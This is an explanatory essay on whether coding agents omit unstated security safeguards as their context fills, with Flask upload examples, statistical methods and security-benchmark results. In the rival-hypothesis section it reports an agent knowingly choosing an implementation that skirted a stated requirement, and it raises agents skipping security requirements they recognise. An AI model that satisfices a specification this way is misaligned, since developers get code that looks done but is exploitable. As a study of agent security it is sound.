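# Security requirements in agent-written code under distracting context

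## Functional, non-functional and implicit requirements in agent-written code

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in repeated steps. Common examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers increasingly hand these agents whole tasks and review less of the result. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work.

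Agent-written code can do everything the developer asked and still be open to attack, partly because developers leave most security requirements unstated, as they would with a colleague. One hypothesis is that an agent would meet these requirements on a short, clean task but neglects them once its context fills with other material, and that this happens before the code stops working. Testing this hypothesis requires defining what counts as a requirement and what counts as filling the context.

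### An upload endpoint, with and without its protections

Take a web application whose users want to store pictures. The developer asks the agent for an endpoint (an address on the server that accepts one kind of request) that saves an uploaded file and returns a link to it. That is a functional requirement, a statement of what the software must do. A non-functional requirement is a statement of how the software must do it, such as securely, quickly or within a given architecture. The following Python code, written for the small web framework Flask, does what the developer asked:

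```python
@app.post("/files")
def upload():
    f = request.files["file"]
    path = os.path.join("static/uploads", f.filename)
    f.save(path)
    return {"url": "/" + path}, 201
```

A reasonable functional test logs in as an ordinary user, uploads `photo.png`, expects the success code 201, follows the link and compares the bytes. This code passes that test even though it lacks input validation, secure defaults and least privilege.

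Input validation means checking whatever comes from outside before using it. Here the client chooses the filename, so an attacker can send `../../app.py` and make the server overwrite its own source code. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, recommends a list of allowed extensions, a filename generated by the application, and a size limit. It also warns against trusting the Content-Type header, since the client sets that too.

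```python
app.config["MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH"] = 5 * 1024 * 1024
...
ext = Path(f.filename).suffix.lower()
if ext not in {".png", ".jpg"}:
    abort(400)
name = uuid4().hex + ext
```

Secure defaults mean that the system refuses access until somebody grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, in words that Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, quote: "the default situation is lack of access". The code above does the reverse. Flask serves everything under `static` to anyone with the link, so each picture is public the moment it lands, and visitors without an account can upload as well. Two changes close it:

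```python
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/uploads")   # outside the folder Flask serves

@app.post("/files")
@login_required
def upload(): ...
```

Least privilege, from the same 1975 paper, is the principle that every program and user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A user needs to read their own pictures but not other users' pictures. The server needs to read and write pictures but never needs to execute them.

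```python
fd = os.open(UPLOADS / name, os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_EXCL, 0o600)

@app.get("/files/<name>")
@login_required
def download(name):
    if owner_of(name) != current_user.id:
        abort(404)
    return send_from_directory(UPLOADS, name)
```

The mode `0o600` lets only the server's account read and write the file, and `O_EXCL` makes the call fail if a file with that name already exists. `owner_of` stands for a database lookup. An endpoint with all of these lines also passes the functional test, so the test does not distinguish the two versions.

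Telling them apart takes an exploit test, which runs an actual attack against the finished program. For the upload, the test might send a file named `../../app.py` and then check whether `app.py` has changed. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts every attempt by an agent or model into one of four outcomes: the code does not build, it fails a functional test, it passes the functional tests but the exploit works, or it passes the functional tests and the exploit has no effect. The third outcome is "correct but exploitable", and the six-line endpoint is a clear example. The functional tests are still needed because an endpoint that rejects every upload would resist every attack.

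Sun and colleagues point out that an exploit test can show that a weakness exists but can't show that code is secure, because a failed exploit leaves other inputs and other weaknesses untested. Researchers usually label a weakness by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. The filename trick is CWE-22 (path traversal), and a download handler with no ownership check is CWE-862 (missing authorization).

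### When a requirement is implicit

An implicit requirement is one that a competent engineer would meet although the request does not state it. For example, the developer who asked for the upload endpoint did not mention filenames or owners. The idea predates coding agents. The ISO definition that the EU Agency for Railways reproduces under *Requirement* covers needs that are "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and explains "generally implied" as custom or common practice. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, also covers what users expect but never explicitly state.

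It can be hard to decide whether a request leaves a requirement unstated, and two papers use different tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies code for hardware, uses entailment instead. It calls a specification *s* security-incomplete for a weakness *w* when at least one obligation needed to avoid *w* does not follow from what *s* states. "Users can see only their own pictures" contains no security vocabulary, but it entails the ownership check, so the check is not implicit under this definition.

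Whether a security requirement is functional or non-functional also depends on how it is worded. Glinz, in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, uses a security example to argue that the rule of thumb separating "what the system does" from "how it behaves" is too coarse. "Prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional by every definition Glinz surveys. If the requirement instead says that the database grants access only to users who have identified themselves by name and password, it becomes functional, though it still concerns security. The same applies to the upload. "Handle files safely" describes a quality, but rewording it as "answer 400 to anything except .png and .jpg" turns it into a behaviour that an ordinary functional test can check. The hypothesis about crowded contexts therefore concerns security requirements that nobody has spelled out in this way.

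The "competent engineer" standard is still imprecise. OWASP also recommends a virus scan where one is available and, ideally, a separate server for the files, but plenty of competent engineers would skip both for a small internal tool. When it is ambiguous whether the code must have a behaviour, *TestJack* treats the case as underspecified and attributes a failed check to a defect in the prompt rather than in the attempt. A test can therefore fairly require protection against path traversal, but not a virus scan.

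### How an agent works and what enters its context

Context is all the text a model is given to produce its next output. For an agent, most of that text arrives during the work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness, the program around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list a directory or run the tests. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

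Before the developer makes a request, the prompt already contains the vendor's instructions, tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user or project, and a description of the local environment. For the upload task, the agent might first search for existing routes, which adds the search results to the context. It then opens the file that handles profile pictures, which adds the whole file, including billing code. It writes the endpoint and runs the tests, which add a forty-line error trace because the upload folder does not exist. It creates the folder, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports that it has finished. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record of reasoning, tool calls and observations the agent's trajectory.

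If the developer now asks for something else, the new prompt includes the old messages and tool calls. The model's context window limits the total number of tokens (word fragments) in its input and output. Near that limit, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with something shorter, such as a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

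Yu and colleagues use "context" more narrowly, to mean the repository code that a tool selects to include with the request. The wider sense suits agents better because an agent's next input includes its own failed attempts.

### Four kinds of context load

Context load is everything in the context beyond the task itself. Treating it as a single quantity would make the hypothesis nearly untestable, because a thousand lines of billing code and one bad example could affect the agent quite differently.

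People usually think of distracting context as irrelevant or long text. The billing code in the upload session is a distractor, meaning text with no bearing on the task. Yu and colleagues call the proposed mechanism dilution, in which unrelated code and length may obscure the relevant part. Length and irrelevance are separate variables, though, since fifty pages on how the project stores files would be long but entirely relevant.

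If insecure existing code affects what an agent writes, it does so through its content rather than its length. Suppose the profile-picture handler also saves files under the client's filename. It is then an insecure exemplar, meaning existing code that does a similar job without the needed safeguard and that the agent can copy. Six lines of it add almost nothing to the length of the context, but they are relevant because agents look up similar code in order to match the project. Yu and colleagues list this mechanism as imitation. Its opposite is exposure, where the agent comes across a safeguard, such as a project helper that already checks filenames, and uses it. A fourth entry on their list is priming, where security-related text might change the output even when it does not apply to the task. Because of this possibility, a tester who adds a safeguard and sees safer code can't yet attribute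 the improvement to the safeguard itself.

Earlier turns contain abandoned attempts, corrections and requests that the developer has since changed. They can mislead the agent as well as distract it, because an old version of the endpoint looks much like the current one. They also trigger compaction, which can delete an instruction, whereas other kinds of distracting context leave it in place.

A request with many explicit requirements burdens the agent even though all of its text is relevant. A developer might ask for thumbnails, progress reporting, three storage backends and a particular naming style at once. The agent has to divide its effort among these items, and the prompt states each of them but not the filename check.

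Practitioners already treat some of these as distinct problems. Anthropic's *Best practices* separately describes the session that wanders between unrelated tasks, the session full of failed corrections, and the instruction file so long that Claude Code ignores half of it. This advice comes from experience with the product, not controlled comparisons, and concerns general performance more than security. Real sessions mix all four kinds of load, so a test has to add them one at a time to separate their effects.

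### The claim, and why someone might expect it

The claim under examination is that, with the agent, task and tests held fixed, adding context load makes the agent omit implicit security requirements at loads where it still meets the functional ones. If so, the secure share of working code (the secure pass rate divided by the functional pass rate) falls as the load rises.

"Before" in this claim means at a lower load, not earlier in a session. A large gap between working code and secure code does not support the claim if the gap is just as large when the context is nearly empty. The claim is wrong if security and functionality decline together in the same proportion. A result for one kind of load is weak evidence about the other three.

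Feedback is probably the best reason to expect the effect. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code stops when the work looks done, but if it has a check that returns pass or fail, it keeps going until the check passes. Functional tests are such checks. Suppose a crowded context causes as many functional slips as security slips in the first draft of the upload endpoint. After a few rounds, the agent has fixed the missing folder, which produces an error, but not the missing filename check, because no test sends `../../app.py`. Security tests are scarce partly because someone has to think up hostile inputs, which Huo and colleagues describe as difficult to do systematically. *TestJack* suggests that training has a similar effect, since rewards based on tests don't reward behaviour that no test covers. If feedback is the cause, giving the agent an exploit test to run should remove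 most of the difference between functional and security slips.

Another reason is that a developer's request describes the function but not the safeguard, so an agent that rereads the request is reminded only of the function. Standing project instructions rarely supply the missing reminder. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files that developers had written for coding agents, and its content analysis found test procedures in 75.9% and security in 14.8%. Hardware projects can be more disciplined and still keep security out of the functional text. Yang and colleagues counted 283 listed countermeasures in OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, all of them in separate configuration files.

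Another possible explanation is limited attention. Anthropic states that performance degrades as the context fills, and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. Limited attention alone predicts that functional code will get worse too, so it can explain why security would get worse first only in combination with feedback or wording. It also fits implicit requirements somewhat awkwardly. Because an implicit rule was never in the context, the agent can only lose track of a cue that would have reminded it of the rule, such as the project's filename helper.

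### The rival hypothesis: nothing erodes

Perhaps the agent never considered the safeguard. Yang and colleagues describe this problem in hardware design, where human designers can recover missing obligations from threat models and review checklists, but the model receives only the functional text, which omits them. On this view, the agent would write the same six-line endpoint with an empty context, and the share of working code that is secure would start low and stay roughly the same however much text a tester adds.

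If an agent omits safeguards because of load, shorter sessions and cleaner contexts should bring them back. If it never considered them, trimming the context won't help, and someone has to state the requirement. Any test of whether load causes the omissions therefore needs a baseline run with almost no load.

A flat line would not show whether the agent had considered the safeguard, however. *TestJack* raises the possibility that agents recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, partly because harnesses often instruct them to make minimal changes. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case with a stated requirement. An agent working on a Python library considered an implementation that met the requirement, then chose another, which its reasoning called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The chosen implementation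 failed two of 69 tests. An agent that considered a safeguard and skipped it at every level of load would also produce a flat line, because the added context would not be the reason for the omission.

Trajectories help here, within limits. If the reasoning mentions path traversal early in the session and the final code ignores it, the "never considered" account fails for that run. The absence of any mention is weaker evidence, since a model need not write down everything that shapes its output. The failure labels of Yu and colleagues also help, because they separate code written with no suitable safeguard in the context from code written when the agent had one in context but neither called nor copied it. Erosion should produce the second kind of failure, but so should plain indifference, and Yu and colleagues caution that their labels show co-occurrence, not causation. To separate erosion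 from indifference, a tester has to run the same task with the same safeguard in context and change only the load.

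## How to measure whether security falls before correctness

A tester can run the same tasks with a nearly empty context and then with a full one, and compare the two sets of programs to see whether security declined more than correctness. The same results can support either answer, depending on what the tester counts.

### Two pass rates and their ratio

Write C for "the program passes all functional tests" and S for "the program passes all security tests". P(C) is then the functional pass rate, P(C and S) is the secure pass rate, and P(S given C) is the secure share of working code. One identity connects them:

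```
P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S given C)
```

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks once in each of two conditions. With a nearly empty context, 80 of its programs work and 40 of those are secure. With a distracting context, 60 work and 24 of those are secure.

| | Nearly empty context | Under load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| P(S given C) | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
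| P(C and S) | 40% | 24% | 0.60 |

The ratios multiply (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60), so their logarithms add (ln 0.75 + ln 0.80 = ln 0.60, or −0.29 − 0.22 = −0.51). The fall in working programs therefore accounts for 56% of the loss and the fall in the secure share for 44%. Percentage-point drops don't add in this way. The drop in P(C) alone would lower the secure pass rate by 10 points and the drop in the secure share alone would lower it by 8, but the two together lowered it by 16, not 18. The logarithmic split doesn't show what caused either loss, and it is undefined if a rate reaches zero.

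P(S) on its own is a poor measure because broken programs can also count as secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker et al., 2024) describes a model tuned for security that answered a request to ping a URL with only comments. The tuning raised an older, security-only score by 18.26 points, to 71.91%, but raised a score that also required the code to work by 3.07 points, to 29.14%.

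The joint measure, secure-pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is both functional and secure. *CWEval* (2025) calls it func-sec@k, and *BaxBench* (2025) calls it sec_pass@k. When k = 1 and every task has the same number of attempts, all three equal P(C and S).

Their conditional measure, secure@k_pass, needs more care because it can differ from P(S given C). *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) still reports a version of it. For k = 1, it averages each task's secure share, and Fu and colleagues count a task with no working attempt as zero. In an invented example, two tasks have ten attempts each. On the first, all ten attempts work and five are secure. On the second, only one attempt works, and it is secure. The average is 0.75, while the pooled share, taken over all working attempts, is 6/11, or 0.55. If load then breaks the second task's only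 working attempt, the average drops to 0.25 and the pooled share only to 0.50, although no working program has lost a safeguard.

### Three meanings of "erodes first"

In the invented example, the functional pass rate, P(C), falls by 20 points and the secure pass rate, P(C and S), falls by 16, so correctness falls first in absolute terms. This comparison favours security because the secure pass rate starts lower and so has fewer points to lose. If load broke half of all programs at random, both rates would halve, but the functional rate would fall by 40 points and the secure rate by 20.

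Security falls first in relative terms, because P(C) drops by 25% while P(C and S), the secure pass rate, drops by 40%. The secure pass rate falls by a larger proportion than P(C) exactly when P(S given C), the share of correct solutions that are secure, falls.

The hypothesis is that security falls at a lower load than correctness, so testing it requires measurements at several load levels. Suppose P(C) stays at 80% with 10,000 tokens of added text and drops to 60% only at 100,000, while the secure share has already dropped from 50% to 42% at 10,000. Security would then have eroded before function. The two-column table above can't show this order because both quantities have already changed by the time they are measured again.

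The tester has to decide beforehand how large a fall counts. Yu and colleagues, for instance, set 3 points as practically relevant before their analysis. Using the first statistically significant fall instead would bias the test towards finding that correctness falls first. The secure share has a larger standard error because it is calculated only from working programs. In the invented example, the standard error is about 4 points for P(C) and 5.6 points for P(S given C), so an equal fall would become significant in P(C) first.

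The number of tests per task also biases the comparison. Suppose load lowers the chance of passing any single test from 99% to 98%, for functional and security tests alike. If a task has one functional test and ten independent security tests, its chance of passing the functional test falls by 1 point, but its chance of passing all ten security tests falls from 90% to 82%, so security seems far more fragile. In *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 passed 72.7% of individual security tests in Python but passed every security test on only 34.5% of tasks. A tester should therefore report results per test as well as per task.

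### A falling share without a new vulnerability

Suppose 16 secure programs and 4 exploitable ones in the invented example stop working under load, and nothing else changes. That leaves 24 secure and 36 exploitable programs, the totals given above. The secure share has fallen from 50% to 40%, although no program has changed from secure to exploitable.

Secure solutions could easily fail functional tests more often than insecure ones. The protected upload endpoint needs a login, an owner lookup and a folder outside the one Flask serves, and a mistake in any of them can make it fail the functional test. The unprotected six-line version has fewer parts that can go wrong. Secure solutions may also be more common on tasks that are harder for other reasons.

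The same totals fit quite different events, even if no program improves:

| Secure → exploitable | Secure → broken | Exploitable → broken | Secure share among the 60 tasks that work both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 40% → 40% |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 50% → 40% |
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 67% → 40% |

Pass rates alone can't tell these rows apart, so the tester has to compare outcomes task by task.

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, discuss trials that measure quality of life a year after treatment, when some patients have died. Comparing only the survivors is misleading because the treatment may have changed who survived. Scoring the dead as zero gives a well-defined effect but mixes survival with quality of life, much as P(C and S) mixes function with security. Many researchers therefore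 study the patients who would survive with or without the treatment. A trial can't identify these patients directly, because each patient is either treated or not. An agent can attempt the same task with and without distracting context, although chance also affects whether any one attempt produces working code.

Both kinds of loss occur in practice. When Yu and colleagues removed safeguards from the context, 56–62% of the lost secure programs became exploitable and the rest stopped working. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, tracked these changes as a model revised its code in response to failed tests. On one benchmark, the revisions made 44 failing programs functional and secure. They also broke eight working programs, but the joint score did not reflect this because those eight were already insecure.

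For the tasks where the code works both times, the tester can apply McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies it to model comparisons. The test ignores tasks whose security verdict stays the same and counts how many flip each way. If load has no effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way. In the middle row of the table, all six flips go from secure to exploitable. The probability that six flips would all go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five flips, it would be about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

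### Controls that isolate the load

The agent, model version, harness, task wording, tests, and limits on steps and cost have to stay the same in runs with and without distracting context. If a run with distracting context hits its cost limit, it counts as a functional failure, so the tester should record how often this happens. The agent must not see the exploit tests, since their feedback could remove the effect under study.

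Adding load usually changes several things at once. An insecure exemplar, for example, also lengthens the context and shifts whatever comes after it. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the exemplar with irrelevant code of the same length at the same position, and when they removed a safeguard, they replaced it with irrelevant code of the same length. The filler also needs checking, because a validator, a vulnerable handler or even security vocabulary in it may change the result through exposure, imitation or priming.

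Agents can give different results on repeated runs even when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, and a single configuration's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose the most likely next token every time, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. This led the agent to run different searches, and one run succeeded while the other failed.

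Results on single tasks vary even more. One agent had an average pass rate of 34.4%, but it would solve only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one of five. If a program is secure in one clean run and exploitable in one loaded run, the result might have changed even without the added context. Comparing clean runs with each other shows how often that happens. Neither of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used ever compacted the conversation, so long sessions may vary more than their results show.

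The experiment needs enough tasks as well as enough runs. More runs make the result on the chosen tasks more precise, but they don't show whether it holds on other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) covers repeated runs on a single task, where detecting a model upgrade took about 21 runs of each model and telling agents apart took roughly 39 to 113. For conclusions about tasks in general, the sample size is the number of tasks. Liang and colleagues had 2,705 attempts but only 31 tasks, and none of their comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

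Kotawala gives the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs:

```
N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²
```

Here d is the difference between the two pass rates, and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Pairing helps because V shrinks when both conditions succeed on the same tasks. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one.

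In Kotawala's example, where the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.3, distinguishing a 65% pass rate from 60% takes 1,028 tasks. Detecting a fall in the secure pass rate from 40% to 35% takes the same number, because the formula treats passes and failures alike. The hypothetical fall from 40% to 24% would take only about 90. Running each task several times reduces V, and therefore the number of tasks needed. Yu and colleagues, with 145 tasks, three runs and six models, estimated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, so a null result from a study of that size would not rule out smaller effects.

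A useful test needs tasks that the agent often solves securely when the context is clean. When the models tested by Yu and colleagues saw only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their programs worked and 12.6% both worked and were secure, so 22% of the working programs were secure. On access-control tasks, the secure pass rate was 2.0%. Distracting context could lower that rate by at most two percentage points, so a steady rate on those tasks would be almost no evidence about whether distraction erodes security.

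Selecting those tasks carelessly creates a false effect. If a tester keeps only the tasks that were secure in one clean run, some will have passed by luck, and a second clean run would already show a fall in security. The baseline should therefore come from new runs that were not used to select the tasks. Liang and colleagues found a related distortion when testing a remedy. Their pilot showed large gains on three tasks chosen because the model had failed on them or had something to repair. The gains shrank when they used all 11 suitable tasks.

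### Static analysis and exploit tests

Static analysis examines code without running it and raises an alarm when it finds a pattern associated with a weakness. It is cheap and needs no working attack, so many studies use it to decide whether code is secure. Yu and colleagues applied both static analysis and exploits to 28,984 programs that had passed their functional tests:

| | Exploit fails | Exploit succeeds |
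|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two methods give different results for 36.8% of the programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploit broke, including some with an off-by-one bounds check, and flagged 27% of those it did not break. As a result, 48% of the programs count as secure by static analysis, but only 24% by exploit.

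An error of this kind that changes with load could create a false load effect, whereas a constant error would make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a crowded context leads an agent to leave out calls that look defensive but do nothing. Static analysis might then report a loss of security even though the code is no easier to attack. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked methods of choosing context. Static analysis favoured some methods whose code merely contained defensive patterns.

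A static tool can closely match human reviewers on the overall share of secure programs and still misjudge many individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check 1,080 programs by hand for one weakness each. The reviewers judged 61% secure, and the static tool Semgrep classified 60% as secure. The totals were close because Semgrep's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but it was right about only 65% of the individual programs. That is a serious problem for a task-by-task comparison, which depends on the individual verdicts.

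Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, examined 654 Python files in which two static analysis tools had found nothing. A language model proposed possible weaknesses, and an agent then tried to exploit them and at least partly succeeded in 95 files (14.5%). The files came from collections of security-sensitive code, so the rate doesn't apply to the ordinary output of coding agents. But both tools missed some whole classes of weakness, such as predictable random numbers (CWE-338).

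Exploit tests are therefore the better primary measure. Static analysis is still worth running, because an alarm on a program that resisted the exploit may point to a vulnerability the exploit doesn't reach.

### Why a failed exploit does not prove security

An exploit tries only particular inputs, so a program can resist it and still be vulnerable. Suppose the agent protects the upload endpoint by deleting every `../` from the filename. This stops an attack with `../../app.py`, but an attacker can send `....//....//app.py`, which the deletion turns into `../../app.py`. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, and these broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. Liang and colleagues kept some attack types hidden from the model. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed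 a hidden one.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. If the agent saves uploads one folder deeper, in `static/uploads/2026`, then `../../app.py` lands in `static` and does not overwrite the real `app.py`. A test that checks only `app.py` would wrongly pass this program, so the test should check whether any file outside the upload folder has changed. Checking the server's reply is not enough. Patir and colleagues give an example of two programs that return the same output for a hostile path, although one tries to open the file and the other rejects the path first.

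Testers can catch some of these errors by first checking that the exploit succeeds against code known to be vulnerable and fails against a repaired version. They can also check that the functional tests reject a version that refuses every request. Yu and colleagues ran all of these checks on their tasks.

Patir and colleagues examined ten failures in handling hostile input and found that nine of the programs had a guard, such as a blocklist or a length limit, that didn't cover the actual attack. If a crowded context turns complete guards into partial ones, both kinds may still block a single standard exploit, and the secure pass rate will stay flat while security gets worse. Running several variants of each exploit at every load level makes this decline easier to detect.

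## Choosing a benchmark, and what agents score on it

Testing whether distracting context makes agent-written code less secure requires tasks with both functional tests and exploits. Writing a hundred such tasks takes a lot of work, but six existing benchmarks already provide them. These benchmarks differ a great deal in how much code the agent writes and in which missing safeguards their tests can detect.

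### From a security fix to a coding task

Most of the newer benchmarks take their tasks from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes this way from open-source Python projects. One task comes from Django, a web framework, where the function `verify_password` compares the password someone types with the stored hash. In simplified form, the vulnerable version looked like this:

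```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_password_usable(stored):
        return False
    return hasher_for(stored).verify(password, stored)
```

Hashing a password is deliberately slow, and Django also does it for usernames that don't exist. An account without a usable password therefore produced a faster answer than a made-up username, so an attacker could work out which accounts were real. The fix does the slow work in that case too:

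```python
        make_password(random_string())   # about as slow as a real check
        return False
```

Turning this fix into a task took six steps:

1. Zhao and colleagues collected over 20,000 security fixes and discarded those that had not also changed the project's tests, since these would supply no test for the flaw.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix, where `verify_password` was still vulnerable.
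3. An agent deleted the function from that version. Nothing from the fix could remain in the code, because the fix did not exist yet.
4. A second agent wrote a feature request from the deleted code, describing what the function does and leaving out security. A third agent compared the request with the fixed code line by line. If the fixed code went beyond the request, the process returned to step 3 with a larger deletion.
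5. The tests that arrived with the fix became the security tests, and the older tests became the functional tests.
6. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets on three versions of the project and kept the task only if the results were as follows:

| Version | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Function deleted | fail | fail |
| Vulnerable function | pass | fail |
| Fixed function | pass | pass |

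The agent under test receives the project without the function, plus the feature request, and has up to 200 steps to write the missing code. It does not see the security tests.

Step 5 is the weak point because a test that a developer wrote for one particular fix may reject other good fixes. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that a public Django test from SusVibes checks for a call to a defensive helper, so code that evens out the timing by other means could fail it. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on implementation details, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

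Wu and colleagues rewrote both sets of tests from scratch for their own benchmark, LSCBench. Many of the tests in their source data only searched the text of the code, so an agent could pass them by adding the right comment. To catch any remaining tests of this kind, they added every line of the fix to the vulnerable code as a comment and required the security tests to fail. They also deleted compiled copies, package caches and the project's Git history, where an agent could have found the original code.

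LSCBench is also better at keeping the security requirement out of its specifications. A review agent and five security experts checked that every clause held for both the vulnerable and the fixed code. If the vulnerable code satisfies the whole specification, the specification can't entail the safeguard, so the requirement is implicit even under the strict definition of Yang and colleagues. The prompt behind SusVibes's main results, by contrast, contained a general reminder to consider security.

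### Six benchmarks side by side

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) and *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) both draw on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs until they crash. In SecRepoBench, the agent fills a gap inside a single C or C++ function. Chen, Huang and colleagues designed SecureVibeBench to put the agent in the position of the human developer who introduced the flaw. The version just before a fix is usually too late for that, so they searched for the change that had introduced each flaw. They could confirm it for only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities, and 105 became tasks.

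BaxBench and DualGauge tasks don't start from an existing project. Each BaxBench task requires a complete web backend, and combining 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks gives 392 tasks. DualGauge, by Patir and colleagues, supplies only a written specification. A language model then judges from a record of the program's execution whether each attack had its forbidden effect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent or model writes | Languages | Security tests | Evaluated on | Highest secure pass rate with the standard prompt |
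|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | A whole backend | Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby, Rust | Expert-written exploits | Models, later agents | 64%, on 28 tasks only (October 2026) |
| SecRepoBench | 318 | Part of one function | C, C++ | Input that crashed the original | Models and agents | 53.5% (April 2026) |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | About 43 lines in two files | C, C++ | Crash input, plus static analysis for new flaws | Agents | 23.8% (2025) |
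| SusVibes | 186 | About 175 lines | Python | Developers' tests from the fix | Agents | 37.4%, on a 200-task version (September 2026) |
| DualGauge | 307 | A program from a specification | Python, C++, JavaScript | Attacks judged by a language model | Models and agents | Under 15% (2025) |
| LSCBench | 450 | About 155, 1,782 or 4,120 lines | Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP, Go | Exploits against the running program | Agents | 25.1% (October 2026) |

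The last column leaves out runs with added security hints and, for SusVibes, solutions that a model recalled from training. The percentages come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. SecRepoBench's best score, for instance, came from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, running in the OpenHands agent. It wrote working code for 76.4% of tasks, and 70% of that code was also secure.

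People often cite SusVibes for a much lower figure. In the 186-task version that Zhao and colleagues published in 2026, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code. 57.0% of its solutions worked, but only 11.8% were also secure, so almost four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure pass rate, 12.9%, among agents that got no security guidance beyond the general reminder.

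On LSCBench in October 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 91.1% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 25.1%. Kimi-K3 passed the functional tests about as often (91.3%) but passed both on only 16.4%.

The BaxBench score needs more caution. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested one framework per run, with 28 tasks in each. Without a security reminder, a single call to a model produced 26 working and 17 secure programs, and an agent using Flask produced 24 working and 18 secure. An unofficial copy of the *BaxBench* leaderboard, saved in February 2026, lists the best model at 38% on the whole benchmark, though that figure may be older than the copy.

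### Scores of the newest agents

The most current scores come from the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a public leaderboard from Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools. It uses a 200-task version of SusVibes. Each agent attempts each task once, with an instruction to follow security best practices but no hint that the code once had a vulnerability.

| Tested | Agent and model | Functional | Secure | Secure share of working code |
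|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

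Security has improved quickly, and not only because more of the code works. The April agent had the same functional pass rate as the March agent but was secure more than twice as often. Scores also depend on the harness. In June 2026, Endor Labs measured Fable 5 at 29% secure under Cursor and about 19% under Claude Code, so each score applies to a model and harness together.

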